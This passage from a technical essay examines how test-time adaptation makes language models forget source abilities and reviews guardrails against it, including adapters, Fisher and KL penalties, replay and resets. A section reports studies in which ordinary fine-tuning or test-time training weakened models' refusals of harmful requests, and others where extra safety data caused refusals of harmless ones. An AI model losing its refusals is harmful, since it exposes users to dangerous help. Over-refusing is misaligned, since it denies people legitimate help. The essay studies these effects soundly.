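This damage can occur even when a method updates only some of the model's parameters, as most methods do. The original Tent changes less than 1% of a classifier's parameters. TLM trains a rank-8 adapter on two matrices per layer, which for Llama 3 8B comes to about 3.4 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model's size. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) trains only an adapter on a frozen model, using sampled solutions to a question before the model answers it.

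However, while an adapter trained on medical questions is attached, every token of every input, including the IT desk's questions, passes through the altered matrices. Because W is frozen, the clinic can get the original model back by removing the adapter, but freezing W doesn't guarantee how the model behaves while the adapter is attached.

In the two-parameter example, changing a alone by 0.3 raises the source loss by 0.45. Changing a by 0.03 and b by 0.3 raises it by only 0.009, one-fiftieth as much, even though this update changes twice as many parameters. Most of the change is in b, which the source loss hardly depends on.

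Zhang and colleagues tested something similar by updating only a tenth of the components and varying which tenth. On tasks absent from source training, accuracy was 78.01% when they updated the components with the smallest learned coefficients, 76.51% for a random tenth and 74.86% for those with the largest coefficients. Updating every component gave 74.37%, so freezing nine-tenths of them helped by only about half a percentage point when the remaining tenth had the largest coefficients. These are target accuracies, so they don't measure how much source performance each choice preserved.

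Training an adapter has also been reported to damage source behaviour directly. *DKL* (2026), which is about adding knowledge from new documents to a model that already follows instructions, cites Ke and colleagues (2025), who observed that training an adapter to predict the documents' text makes the model worse at following instructions. TLM uses the same kind of loss on the same kind of model, with patients' questions in place of documents. Someone using TLM should therefore check instruction following among the first abilities they test.

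### Adapters against full updates

Hu and colleagues' GSM8K test is the most direct comparison of adapters with full updates in test-time adaptation. The adapter preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability. They show this in a figure but don't give the scores in the text or the supplement, so it's hard to say how large the difference is.

They suggest that the adapter forgets less because it changes only a small subset of the parameters, but it may also forget less because it adapted less. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its arithmetic ability, and they don't report how much each version improved on the specialist questions in this test. A fair comparison would measure what each version lost after both had improved equally on those questions.

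The learning rate makes this a real possibility. In its first step, the optimiser Adam changes each trained number by about the learning rate, which Hu and colleagues list as 0.00005 for the specialist domains. With full updates, every entry of W changes by about that much. With an adapter, the entries of B change by that much instead, and each entry of W′ changes by the sum of eight products, each multiplying the change in an entry of B by an entry of A. If the entries of A are around 0.02, that sum is at most 8 × 0.00005 × 0.02 = 0.000008, less than a sixth of the change under full updates. So if both versions used the listed rate, the adapter began with a much smaller update to each matrix it adapted, and it left most of the model's matrices unchanged.

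I still expect adapters to help preserve source knowledge, because they prevent the weights from changing in most directions, and a random change to a large model's weights will usually affect something the source tasks use. But the GSM8K test doesn't show that adapters preserve more than full updates with a lower learning rate would.

### Measuring change in the outputs

The distance that parameters move might predict forgetting better than the number of parameters that change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, in many ways, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table shows how well several measures of change predicted this forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve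 accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on digits, averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on digits, averaged over the adapted model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, scaled by each weight's importance for clothing | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The importance-scaled measure is the closest to the curvature term because it gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the source predictions, much as the two-parameter example weights a by 10 and b by 0.1. It would predict the damage perfectly in that example, but here it accounts for only 58% of the variation. The Taylor expansion describes the loss near the starting point, and a whole training run probably moves well beyond that. The expansion therefore explains why forgetting happens but can't reliably predict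 how much will occur.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This is surprising because the measure doesn't involve the clothing pictures, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic explanation for it. Patients' messages would therefore give a clinic some indirect information about source performance, since computing this KL divergence takes neither labels nor source data. But someone would first have to run source tests to find out how KL divergence relates to forgetting in the clinic's model.

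The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is also weaker in language models, where the R² was 0.71. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments in *Retaining by Doing* and found that the relationship didn't always hold. A small KL divergence on a clinic's patient messages therefore doesn't prove that the model still works as well for the IT desk.

### Training on the model's own answers

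Both papers compared supervised fine-tuning on answers from other sources with reinforcement learning, which uses on-policy data, meaning answers that the model generates in its current state. For fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues used only the correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

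| Model and target task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | RL: gain | RL: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
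| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than fine-tuning. On general knowledge and arithmetic, it gained about as much as fine-tuning or far more, with almost no loss on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the two methods' best retention at each level of new-task accuracy, so reinforcement learning's better retention can't be explained by it having learned less.

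Their explanation is that a task often has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. In the digit task, any even digit is a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Suppose the model, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "8" 0.19, "0" 0.01, and odd digits 0.20 in total. Rewarding every even answer equally can change the probabilities to 0.75 for "4", 0.2375 for "8" and 0.0125 for "0", a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original. Fine-tuning the model to answer "0" for every even digit also leads to perfect accuracy, but the KL divergence is 4.6.

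Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. They also trained the small network by supervised learning on labels chosen to keep the KL divergence from that model as low as possible, and it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends more on the training answers than on the algorithm.

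To limit forgetting, the answers also have to be fairly recent. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers that the original model had written, the models still forgot a lot. When the models instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing. A likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers pushes the model towards their exact wording, including arbitrary choices that it would otherwise make differently each time.

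### When the pseudo-labels are wrong

TTRL, the majority-vote method, is on-policy because it rewards the model's current solutions, while TLM is off-policy because it trains on text that patients wrote. If these findings carry over to test-time adaptation, TLM should forget more than TTRL for the same gain on the target domain. But in both papers the rewards came from checking against the right answer, while TTRL's come from a vote that may be wrong.

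Part of the argument still holds when the labels are wrong. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards the nearest distribution that always earns the reward, whether or not the rewarded answer is correct. If a share κ of the model's samples gives the most common answer, the nearest distribution that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of −log κ from the original. This divergence is 0.11 when κ is 90% and 1.80 when κ is 16.6%, as it was for Zuo and colleagues' maths model on AIME.

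This suggests that a large majority for a wrong answer could ruin the model's answer to that question while causing little forgetting elsewhere, because the model hardly has to change. Scattered votes require a much larger change, and their majority is more likely to be wrong. An unreliable signal may therefore cause more forgetting than a reliable one, even with on-policy training.

A wrong label could also do harm that the KL divergence on target questions doesn't reflect. Suppose a clinic's model calculates doses by body weight, and most of its solutions fail to convert pounds to kilograms. Rewarding those solutions would barely change its dosing answers, because most of them already contain the mistake. But it might make the model more likely to skip unit conversions in other tasks that it used to get right. Neither paper tests this, which would require training with right and wrong majority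 labels, matching the runs on KL divergence and comparing what each run had forgotten.

Training a model on its own outputs does not by itself protect its existing knowledge. The language-model version of Tent does this and still collapsed on several specialist subjects. Tent makes the model more certain of its prediction at every point in the text, while reinforcement learning favours some complete answers over others and lets the model word them in many ways.

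### Losing the ability to refuse

Models also learn before release to refuse harmful requests, and adaptation can damage this behavior too. A clinic would be unlikely to notice, because patients rarely ask for anything the model should refuse. The adaptation loss and the accuracy on patients' questions could both look fine while the model refused harmful requests less often.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and responses, using a low-rank adapter. They then gave it 700 harmful prompts and had a scoring model rate the responses from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37. When they added 150 randomly chosen examples of safe responses to the training data, the average fell to 1.48, and with 1,000 examples it fell to 0.57.

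The experiment compares fine-tuned models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much of the harmfulness came from fine-tuning. On that question, Pham and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. We would expect this from the interference argument, because ordinary instruction data almost always shows the model complying, and the loss doesn't measure changes in how the model would respond to a harmful request.

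This was supervised training on written responses, which test-time adaptation doesn't have. But it took only about 470 steps (three passes through 20,000 examples in batches of 128), while TLM takes nearly 5,000 steps on a single domain, each on one question. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that ordinary prompt-only updates weakened refusals in several smaller models but barely in two larger ones.

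On-policy training may also do less damage to refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets among their non-target tasks, and the average drop across those tasks under reinforcement learning was close to zero when the target was general knowledge or arithmetic. But an average can hide a drop on one task, so a clinic that cares about refusals would need to check the safety scores separately.

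Refusing too often also departs from source behaviour. Pham and colleagues found that adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests. They tested for this with prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?", a normal question for an IT desk.

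## Ways to preserve source behaviour

A clinic that adapts its model to patients' messages can add a constraint that keeps the model close to its source behaviour, so that the IT desk's answers change less.

Most methods for preserving source behaviour come from work on image classifiers or from training models on several tasks in turn. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) points out that researchers have evaluated TTRL and related methods on one fixed task at a time. It describes adapting language models without losing earlier abilities as largely unexplored.

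| What the design holds fixed | Extra information needed | Extra cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the weights | None, or source examples for choosing them | None; usually saves memory | Those weights stay the same |
| Important weights, loosely | Source inputs | Two stored numbers per trained weight | None |
| Output probabilities, loosely | Inputs on which to compare models | Running the original model as well | Small changes on those inputs, if the measured distance stays small |
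| Step sizes, within limits | None, or labelled examples for learning them | Little | At most a limit on how far the weights move |
| Answers to stored examples | Source examples or earlier answers | Extra training steps | None for other inputs |
| A complete copy of the model | A rule for when to use it | Storage | Exact source behaviour whenever the copy answers |
| All the weights, with changes only to the prompt | None | Longer prompts and more generated text | Exact source behaviour once the added text is gone |

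### Freezing some of the weights

A gradient mask restricts an update to chosen weights:

θ′ = θ − η M ⊙ ∇L

The mask M contains a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each weight that may not, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Choosing a mask at random requires no information about the source domain, but choosing one to protect particular abilities requires source examples that show which weights those abilities depend on.

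*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) compares several restrictions during ordinary training on a new language, not during test-time adaptation. The table averages a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on the T3 benchmark after training on each of five languages. The model scored 0.851 before training.

| Which weights could change | Average T3 score |
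|---|---|
| All | 0.797 |
| Those with the largest gradients | 0.795 |
| A low-rank adapter | 0.824 |
| A selection based on weight size | 0.822 |
| A random selection | 0.835 |

Training a random selection of weights avoided about 70% of the loss of source-domain knowledge caused by full training, while training only the weights with the largest gradients avoided none of it. Updates may change the outputs mostly through these large-gradient weights, so freezing the others leaves most of the change in place. A method that learns less of the new language would also tend to retain more, so retention scores alone don't identify the best method.

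### Frozen weights with changed outputs

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a frozen matrix W, and adaptation adds the rank-one matrix u₂v₂ᵀ. Here v₂ is a vector of length 1 that represents a patient's use of "patch", and u₂ is the change that adaptation makes to the layer's output for that input. For any input x, the new output is

(W + u₂v₂ᵀ)x = Wx + (v₂ · x)u₂

When x is v₂, the output shifts by u₂, as intended. Let v₁, also of length 1, represent the IT desk's use of "patch", and suppose v₁ and v₂ overlap, with v₁ · v₂ = 0.5. The output for v₁ then shifts by 0.5u₂, even though W is unchanged.

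If we know v₁, we can remove the overlap by adding u₂(v₂ − 0.5v₁)ᵀ instead. The output for v₁ then stays the same, but the output for v₂ shifts by only 0.75u₂, a quarter less than intended, because (v₂ − 0.5v₁) · v₂ = 1 − 0.25. Protecting each further source direction that overlaps with v₂ reduces the shift further, and if the source inputs span every dimension of the layer, the only update that protects them all is zero.

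*Locas* (2026) measures how much a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, falls after the model memorises a whole book during use. With a low-rank adapter, the score fell by 0.6% at rank 64, and the drop grew with the number of trainable parameters. A parallel pathway called Locas-GLU caused significantly less forgetting.

*Locas* attributes the difference to the pathway's design, which leaves the original weights unchanged. But a low-rank adapter on a frozen matrix also leaves them unchanged, since (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx, so the difference may instead come from gating. A gated linear unit (GLU) multiplies its output by a factor that depends on the input and can be close to zero for inputs unlike the book. In the example above, the adapter shifts the IT desk's output by half of u₂, while a gate that opens only when the overlap exceeds 0.6 would leave that output unchanged.

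### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets every weight change but makes some changes expensive. It adds a penalty to the loss:

L(x; θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

θ_i⁰ is the original value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight. It is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions on source inputs.

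For the earlier source loss, ½(10a² + 0.1b²), F is 10 for a and 0.1 for b. Suppose the target loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², which is lowest when both parameters equal 1. Starting from zero, unrestricted adaptation moves both parameters to 1, which lowers the target loss from 1 to 0 but raises the source loss from 0 to 5.05. With the F-weighted penalty at λ = 1, a stops at 0.09 and b at 0.91. This achieves 58% of the possible target gain and raises the source loss to only 0.08. A penalty that weighted both parameters equally would achieve only 24% of the gain at the same source loss.

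EATA added a penalty of this kind to entropy minimisation for image classifiers. It estimates F from a small set of unlabelled source-like images, using the classifier's own predictions as labels.

In tests by Zheng and colleagues, adapting a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GSM8K lowered its GSM8K score from 82.5% to 70.2% with Tent and to 75.1% with EATA. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of EATA's penalty from that of its filter, and it doesn't measure performance on other tasks.

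Fisher penalties treat each weight separately and use importance values measured at the starting point. This may be why importance-scaled weight change only moderately predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment. In a low-rank adapter, a penalty computed at the starting point also leaves the matrix A unprotected. The matrix B starts at zero, so changing A alone has no effect on the output, and every entry of A has a Fisher value of zero.

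### Staying close to the original outputs

A KL penalty directly limits how far the adapted model's output probabilities move from the original model's. SyTTA, which trains on the question and the first few answer tokens, includes one. What the penalty protects depends on the inputs used to compare the two models. A penalty computed on patients' messages limits changes to the answers patients get, but the IT desk's answers can still change. To protect the IT desk's answers directly, the clinic would have to run both models on some IT questions as well. It wouldn't need the correct answers, because the original model's probabilities are the reference.

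If the KL divergence between the original and adapted models' answers to a question is at most ε, the probability of any kind of answer can change by at most √(ε/2). For example, if the original model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 and the divergence over complete answers is 0.02, the adapted model refuses with probability at least 0.85. But a KL penalty only discourages a large divergence, so researchers still need to measure the divergence that training produces. A small average over many questions can also hide a large change on one of them.

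The reference model matters too. If a majority answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the best distribution under a KL penalty of strength τ (tau) is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

where π_ref is the reference model and r is the reward. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and starts with a probability of 0.5. With τ = 1 and the original model as the reference, its probability rises to 0.73 and stays there, however many rounds of training follow. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as the reference, the odds multiply by e every time, and after five rounds the probability is 0.993.

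PC-Dr.DPO, the cautious majority-vote method from Wang and colleagues, uses a moving reference of this kind to keep each update close to the model that generated the solutions used for training. The moving reference makes each round more stable but does not limit how far the model can eventually move from the original.

### Updating only when a risk score is high

Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, present CAP-TTA, a method for reducing bias and toxicity in stories. It works as follows:

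1. The model writes a segment of a story, usually 128 tokens.
2. Three toxicity classifiers score the segment, and the method averages their scores.
3. If the average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3, a low-rank adapter takes ten steps that make some stored safe text more probable. Otherwise the adapter stays as it is.
4. The model writes the next segment. The adapter resets before the next prompt.

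The method needs toxicity classifiers and a supply of safe text, so it uses more outside information than test-time adaptation on inputs alone.

Its theory starts from the distribution closest to the original whose average bias score stays within a limit:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(−β b(y))

Here p₀ is the original model, b(y) is the bias score of a continuation y, and β is just large enough to meet the limit. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.4 for a biased continuation with a score of 1, and 0.45 and 0.15 for two safe ones with scores of 0. With a limit of 0.2, the probabilities become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first safe continuation is still three times as likely as the second, so the adjustment preserves the model's other behaviour.

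CAP-TTA trains on stored sentences, some of them from Wikipedia, instead of computing this distribution, which is impractical for whole texts. This training makes such sentences more probable even if the original model wouldn't have written anything similar, so the update may change the story's style as well as its bias.

To limit each step, the method divides each parameter's gradient by its Fisher value (plus a small constant). For the same gradient, a parameter with a Fisher value of 10 moves about a hundredth as far as one with a value of 0.1. Shen and colleagues estimate the Fisher values once, from ten batches of two safe texts. Dividing by these values approximates a limit on KL divergence from the current adapter, so the reference changes with each step here too, but only until the next prompt.

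The threshold limits the number of updates. If no update moves the adapter by more than 0.25, three updates can't move it by more than 0.75. Shen and colleagues argue that bounding this distance reduces forgetting. But limiting how far the parameters move doesn't necessarily limit how much the model's behaviour changes, as the example with *a* and *b* shows.

The table gives their results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, tested on 300 prompts likely to produce toxic stories. The stories' perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, is a rough check on their fluency.

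| Version | Segments that triggered an update | Bias score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | None | 0.452 | 13.49 |
| No threshold | 100% | 0.456 | 13.46 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 87% | 0.456 | 13.20 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 49% | 0.469 | 13.59 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 26% | 0.443 | 13.12 |

The default threshold has the lowest bias score in the table, but the differences are small. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so an average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.01. The bias score also doesn't rise or fall steadily with the threshold, which suggests much of the variation is chance. A separate run with a threshold of 0.22 and gentler steps updated after 78% of segments and reached 0.437, so frequent updates aren't necessarily harmful.

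Using Adam instead of the Fisher-scaled steps gave a bias score of 0.468, and each round of updates took 5.3 seconds instead of 0.8. The two versions used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling. The time saved with the Fisher-scaled steps is a clearer result than the difference in bias.

Shen and colleagues state that CAP-TTA prevents catastrophic forgetting. Their main tests measure the bias and fluency of stories, so they would not detect whether the adapted model had become worse at arithmetic, for example. The reset does prevent damage from carrying over to the next prompt.

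### Learning a step size for each layer

Xu and colleagues also reset their adapter after every prompt. Within a prompt, a small auxiliary network scales the steps:

φ_ℓ′ = φ_ℓ − η s_ℓ ∇L(x)

φ_ℓ is the adapter in layer ℓ, the gradient is with respect to that adapter, and s_ℓ is a multiplier that can't be negative. The auxiliary network chooses new multipliers for each prompt and each step, with separate ones for the query and value matrices. In practice, the multipliers of neighbouring layers can differ by orders of magnitude. They are largest on average at the first step and then fall quickly.

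The table shows the average loss per token on the reference answers after five steps, for the mixed benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed. A lower loss means the model gave the reference answers a higher probability.

| Model | Unadapted | Fixed rate | One learned multiplier per step | Learned multipliers per layer and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.21 | 11.50 | 2.27 | 1.70 |
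| Qwen3 32B | 2.18 | 2.17 | 2.09 | 1.89 |

A single multiplier per step kept the Llama model from collapsing, but after five steps the model was still slightly worse than the unadapted one. Only separate multipliers for each layer produced a large improvement. Xu and colleagues found that averaging the multipliers over many prompts could remove some of the gain, so the right step sizes seem to depend partly on the prompt.

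Before deployment, the auxiliary network learns from about 30,000 labelled examples for each combination of model and dataset, so it may have learned which layers to change to produce the expected style of answer. A clinic without thousands of answered questions from its own patients would have to use a network trained on other data, and Xu and colleagues warn that such a network may not transfer well.

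The control also doesn't always prevent harm. On a set of short factual questions, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a Rouge-Lsum score of 0.277 unadapted, 0.029 after five fixed-rate steps and 0.251 after five controlled steps. The auxiliary network learns only to lower the loss on target answers, so its training doesn't discourage steps that damage source performance. The reset protects against that damage. Developers could add a source loss to the network's training, which would make the network itself a safeguard for source performance.

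### Replaying stored examples

Replay keeps some source examples and trains on them during adaptation:

L(x; θ) + μ S(θ; examples)

S is the ordinary supervised loss on the stored examples, and μ (mu) sets its weight. For example, the IT desk could supply 100 questions with good answers. If an update made those answers less probable, S would rise, and its gradient would push the model back towards them. SyCo keeps a small buffer of such examples, and Pham and colleagues' safety examples served the same purpose in ordinary fine-tuning.

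Replay requires storing labelled data and computing extra gradients on it. It also protects some abilities better than others. If the stored data consists of 100 questions about software patches, answers about passwords may still get worse. A model that sees the same 100 examples thousands of times may also memorise them.

Stored prototypes take less space than stored source messages. For a clinic's model that sorts patient messages into two classes, a prototype is the average internal representation of the source messages in one class, so the clinic can store two vectors and doesn't have to keep any patient's message. Adaptation can then penalise shifts in each class's average representation away from its prototype. But new messages have no labels, so the method has to assign them to classes using the model's own predictions. If the model marks a slangy description of a stroke as routine,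 the penalty may pull that message's representation closer to the routine prototype. It's also unclear what the classes would be for a model that writes free text.

PC-Dr.DPO stores its own answers instead. When all of a model's sampled solutions to a question agree, it caches them. If a later vote on the same question produces a different answer, the method ignores the new vote and trains on the cached solutions:

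L_cache = −(1/|C|) Σ log π(y | x)

where C is the set of cached solutions to question x. Wang and colleagues tested the cache separately with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500. Accuracy was 58.4% with it and 56.3% without it, and without it the majority labels gradually became less accurate.

The cache contains answers to target questions, so it helps preserve what the model could do early in adaptation but does not directly protect source-domain knowledge. It also preserves early mistakes: if all the solutions to a problem first end in 12 and the majority later moves to the correct answer, 15, the cache pushes the model back to 12. The cache works only when questions recur, as they did in the MATH-500 run, which went through the same 500 problems 40 times. A clinic may never receive exactly the same message twice.

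### Resets and stored copies

A full reset restores the original parameters, which removes all the accumulated damage but also everything useful the model learned during adaptation. With a low-rank adapter, a reset takes almost no resources.

A partial reset is a compromise between restoring all the weights and restoring none. CoTTA, a 2022 method for image models, restores a small random share of the weights to their original values after each update. Suppose every update moves a weight by 0.001 in the same direction and each weight has a 1% chance of being restored. The average distance from the original value then levels off at about 0.1, whereas without restoration it would reach 5 after 5,000 updates. Partial resets limit the average drift of the weights, but the outputs may still change a lot.

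Keeping the original model alongside the adapted one preserves source behaviour exactly, but requires a rule for choosing between them. The simplest rule is to choose by where the question came from. For example, a clinic could connect its patient portal to the adapted model and its IT desk to the original. If all questions arrive through one channel, a classifier has to sort them, and its mistakes can reduce accuracy on IT questions. If the original model answers 90% of IT questions correctly, the adapted one answers 70%, and the classifier sends a random 5% of IT questions to the adapted model, accuracy on IT questions is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%.

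The clinic could also return to the original model when adaptation appears to be failing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a statistical test that uses a changing model's uncertainty to track its error without labels. The test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running error exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error on source data.

This is useful as a warning, but the clinic can't use it to choose between models. Suppose the original model gets 5% of source messages and 30% of patients' messages wrong, and adaptation cuts the error rate on patients' messages to 20%. An alarm would be justified, since 20% is well above 5%, but going back to the original model would make the patients' answers worse. To choose, the clinic needs to compare the two models on the same recent messages, which requires some labels. The test also runs on incoming patients'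 messages, so it can't detect damage to the IT desk's answers unless IT questions are part of the stream.

### Adapting through the prompt

TF-TTCL, the method by Zheng and colleagues in which the model writes rules for itself, leaves all the weights frozen. For each question, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model retrieves up to 30 rules about what to do and up to 30 about what to avoid, choosing those most similar to the question.
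2. With these rules in its prompt, it writes the answer that the user will see.
3. It rewrites the question in four ways and answers each version.
4. For questions with a single right answer, a majority vote divides the answers into better and worse ones.
5. The model compares the most confident answer from each group and writes new rules, which it stores for later questions.

One example question asks how many slices Henry and three friends each get from seven pizzas cut into eight slices each. Dividing the 56 slices by four gives 14, while leaving out Henry and dividing by three gives almost 19. The model compared these answers and wrote a rule to include everyone mentioned when counting the people who share something.

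The method raised the Llama 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5% to 87.5%, compared with 85.1% for TLM. Average Rouge-Lsum on the four specialist subjects rose from 0.173 to 0.219. Answering took 4.1 seconds per question instead of 2.1, even with several calls running in parallel. Because the method needs no access to the weights, Zheng and colleagues could also use it on commercial models.

The ablations leave some doubt about what the rules contribute. GSM8K accuracy was 86.0% without the step that compares better and worse answers. It was 87.4% with randomly chosen rules instead of the most similar ones, a difference of about one question from the full method. The relevance of the rules hardly matters on mathematics, and perhaps any list of advice makes the model work more carefully. Relevance mattered more on the finance questions, where random rules lowered the score from 0.286 to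 0.267.

Deleting the rules restores the original model exactly, but while they are in the prompt, the frozen model can behave differently on source questions. Retrieval picks the most similar rules without requiring a minimum similarity. If the store contains only rules from the skin clinic, a question from the IT desk about a software patch will still retrieve dozens of them, perhaps including one that says a patch is an area of skin. A separate store for each department would prevent this, but the system would again need to know which department is asking. Majority voting can also produce a bad rule, which then affects later answers until someone removes it.

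### When a constraint is too tight

A guardrail can preserve source behaviour perfectly by preventing the model from adapting at all. The table shows the effect of increasing the strength λ of the Fisher penalty in the earlier two-parameter example.

| λ | Share of the possible target gain | Source loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.05 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.083 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.013 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.0004 |

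The first increase, from 0 to 1, removes 98% of the source damage and 42% of the gain. Going from 10 to 100 removes most of the remaining gain, though the source damage at 10 is already very small. A clinic would probably stop well before 100, but it would need to measure both losses to get these figures.

Other guardrails can also prevent useful adaptation. A mask can freeze every useful weight, and a risk threshold can be so high that no segment ever exceeds it. A cache that contains a wrong answer to every question blocks the corrections that adaptation was supposed to make. In Shen and colleagues' tests, plain gradient descent preserved the model's fluency but did not reduce its bias. The average perplexity of the stories barely changed (13.50 against 13.49), and the bias score rose slightly.

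How strictly to limit adaptation also depends on the model. A fixed rate low enough to protect Xu and colleagues' Llama model would probably have left their Qwen model almost unadapted, although the Qwen model improved with layer-wise control.

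## Measuring what was gained and what was lost

An evaluation of test-time adaptation needs one number for the target domain and another for the source domain. Target gain is

R = A(after) − A(before)

where A is the model's score on target tests. Forgetting is

F = C(before) − C(after)

where C is its average score over a set of source tests. A negative F means that the source scores improved. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use both definitions for models trained on human preferences, which can also lose general abilities.

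Suppose a clinic's model improves from 70% to 76% on patients' questions, so R is 6 points. Its scores on arithmetic, software and instruction following go from 80, 70 and 90 to 80, 52 and 93. Their average, C, falls from 80 to 75, so F is 5 points, although the software score fell by 18. Kim and colleagues choose training data to maximise R − F, which is 1 here. This measure gives a point gained on patients' questions the same weight as a point lost elsewhere, which serves the clinic's IT desk poorly. The clinic should look at R, F and each source score separately.

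### Counting individual answers

Losses can also go unnoticed within a single test. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after adaptation, but gets ten of them wrong that it used to get right, and makes up for these with ten others. F is zero, yet the model now fails a seventh of the questions it used to answer correctly. The ten new correct answers don't help someone who relied on the ten that were lost.

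Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count these changes question by question. They compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. On such tests, some changes come from guessing. If a model has accuracy a on questions with k options and guesses at random when it doesn't know, its share of lucky guesses is

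x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

Some losses are due to chance, because a model can guess a question correctly before training and miss it afterward. Multiplying the share of questions guessed correctly before training by the error rate after it gives an estimate of these losses. Suppose each question has four options, accuracy is 70% both times, and every wrong answer is a random guess. Guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the 30% of wrong answers imply that another 10% were guessed correctly. The estimate is then 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. If the model lost ten answers out of 100 questions, seven remain after the correction.

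The table gives some of their corrected results, as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Further training on code, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further training on mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset (LIMO), Qwen2.5 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
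| Mathematics training on a large dataset (OpenMath2), Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

In the first row, losses and gains nearly cancel, so the average score barely moves, but the results differ a lot by category. The Llama model lost 7.3% and gained 19.3% on mathematics, but lost 25.3% and gained 3.9% on "culture". The culture category is narrower than its name suggests, with only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. Harmon and colleagues conclude that forgetting is mostly low to moderate in current training pipelines, and that larger models usually forget less. These pipelines train models before release, so the figures don't measure how much models forget during test-time adaptation.

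The chance correction may also be too small. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on the other 40, both before and after adaptation. It scores about 70% each time and has lost no knowledge. But each guess has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of being right before adaptation and wrong after, so about 7.5 answers still go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 3 of them, because it uses the error rate over all questions (30%) instead of the error rate on guesses (75%).

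Real models often repeat the same wrong answer, which makes the problem smaller. Harmon and colleagues think training left Intellect-2 largely unchanged, and its corrected losses and gains were only 1.3% and 1.4%. A clinic can measure this noise directly by running the unadapted model twice on the source tests and counting how many answers change.

### Lower perplexity and usable knowledge

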